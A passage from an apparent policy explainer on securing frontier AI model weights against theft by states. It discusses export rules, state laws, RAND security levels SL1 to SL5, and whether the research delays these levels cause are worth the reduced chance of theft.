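The American government has regulated the export of weights, but it has never required companies to protect them at a particular level. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open one, on the reasonable assumption that nobody would steal a model worse than one they could download for free. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026.

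Even if the rule had survived, its threshold would have become less useful as methods improved, because developers could have built increasingly dangerous models without reaching it.

Lohn told Congress's US-China commission in April 2026 that two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require companies to report incidents but describe cyber defenses only in abstract terms. He recommended more specific federal standards for companies that can afford them. SB 53 already identifies such companies by their spending on compute and by annual revenue of at least $500 million.

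Lohn suggested that if Congress won't pass a law, the cybersecurity agency CISA might be able to order AI companies to adopt certain protections or at least to report breaches. The Transportation Security Administration did this for pipelines and railways under both Biden and Trump. But CISA has lost staff to layoffs, and Lohn acknowledged that it was already overburdened.

A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, a problem that Aschenbrenner described in 2024 and Anthropic warned investors about in its prospectus. A mandatory standard would help, but choosing its level is difficult. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should include and differed only over details of SL3. A law could therefore require SL3 without much technical controversy, though it would mostly oblige OpenAI and Anthropic to finish what they have nearly done. Keeping out a state takes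 SL4 or SL5, and the experts disagreed about which measures work at those levels.

Amodei has proposed a framework that would not set a required security level in law. Before training a new frontier model or using it internally, a company would have to assess the risks, including security risks, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model. Regulators could block the training if they found the risk unacceptable. This is more flexible than a list of measures, but regulators would have to make a difficult judgment using evidence that comes largely from the company.

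Lohn also proposed that Congress demand assurances about security before it helps AI companies with energy, water, financing or exemptions from regulations. Otherwise, he argued, taxpayers might pay for technology that ends up in China. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the Gladstone report, told TIME that companies might build dozens of data centers that they could not later secure to the necessary standard. Attaching conditions to public support could get companies to address security before they build, though it would have less effect on those that can build without the government's help.

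### Whether SL4 or SL5 is worth the delay

Nobody has published an estimate of what SL4 or SL5 would cost either company, but money is probably the smaller part of the difficulty. If each of the 100 employees Anthropic is moving earned $350,000 a year, Epoch AI's estimate for a junior researcher, their salaries would total $35 million a year, a few percent of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. Secure buildings and special hardware would add much more, though companies already spend tens of billions of dollars on data centers.

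The time lost to security is easier to compare with the benefit. Anthropic's delay was six weeks, or 1.4 months, and the American lead is six and a half months. A Chinese developer that stole the newest American model would temporarily erase that lead. Counting only months of lead, the delay is worthwhile if it makes such a theft at least 21 percentage points less likely (1.4 / 6.5). If SL4 slowed all of a company's work by 10 percent, the company would lose 1.2 months a year, and SL4 would have to reduce the yearly chance of theft by about 18 percentage points to be worthwhile.

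Those are large reductions, and the calculation overstates the loss from the theft, because a stolen model becomes outdated and the thief then falls behind again. It also overstates how much the delay would set back the United States, since OpenAI and Google can keep training while Anthropic waits. Most importantly, it omits the harm someone could do with a stolen model after removing its safeguards. Because that harm falls mainly on people outside the company, while the company bears most of the delay, a company that considers only its own interests will choose too little security.

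Investors may not punish the delay as much as companies fear. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines. But index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

SL4 could reduce the number of thefts even if it can't stop China's best spies. The most capable states can run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. At SL3, OpenAI's weights are a possible target for any of the standard operations, while at SL4 a state would probably have to use one of its few best teams, which it might need for a military target.

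One argument against SL4 is that nobody knows how well it would work. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top operations. If the first group is right, SL4 is unnecessary, and if the second is right, even SL5 would do little against China's best teams. The experts also disagreed about access to the weights. Some said security was impossible unless the company cut the number of people with access to the low tens, and others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

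A secure interface would reduce the disruption to research, since few researchers need to handle the weight file itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to hamper research less when it protects weights than when it protects research secrets, which makes SL4 easier to justify for weights than equivalent rules for secrets.

A company can also reserve SL4 for its most valuable unreleased models. Anthropic's restricted clusters follow this approach by giving the strongest protection to its most sensitive models. On 2 December the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant but not immediate threat to encryption. A spy who stole the models behind those discoveries might be able to reproduce the discoveries.

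SL5 is harder to combine with selling a model. RAND's version keeps the weights on a fully isolated network except when the model is serving customers, and RAND said in 2024 that companies would need new technology to serve customers at that level. A model used only inside the company would be easier to isolate, and the most obvious candidate would be one that automates AI research. But Anthropic thinks it could have such a model early in 2027, and some SL5 measures take years to put in place. If its forecast is right, the first models that can automate AI research will probably be protected by defenses designed mainly to stop criminals.
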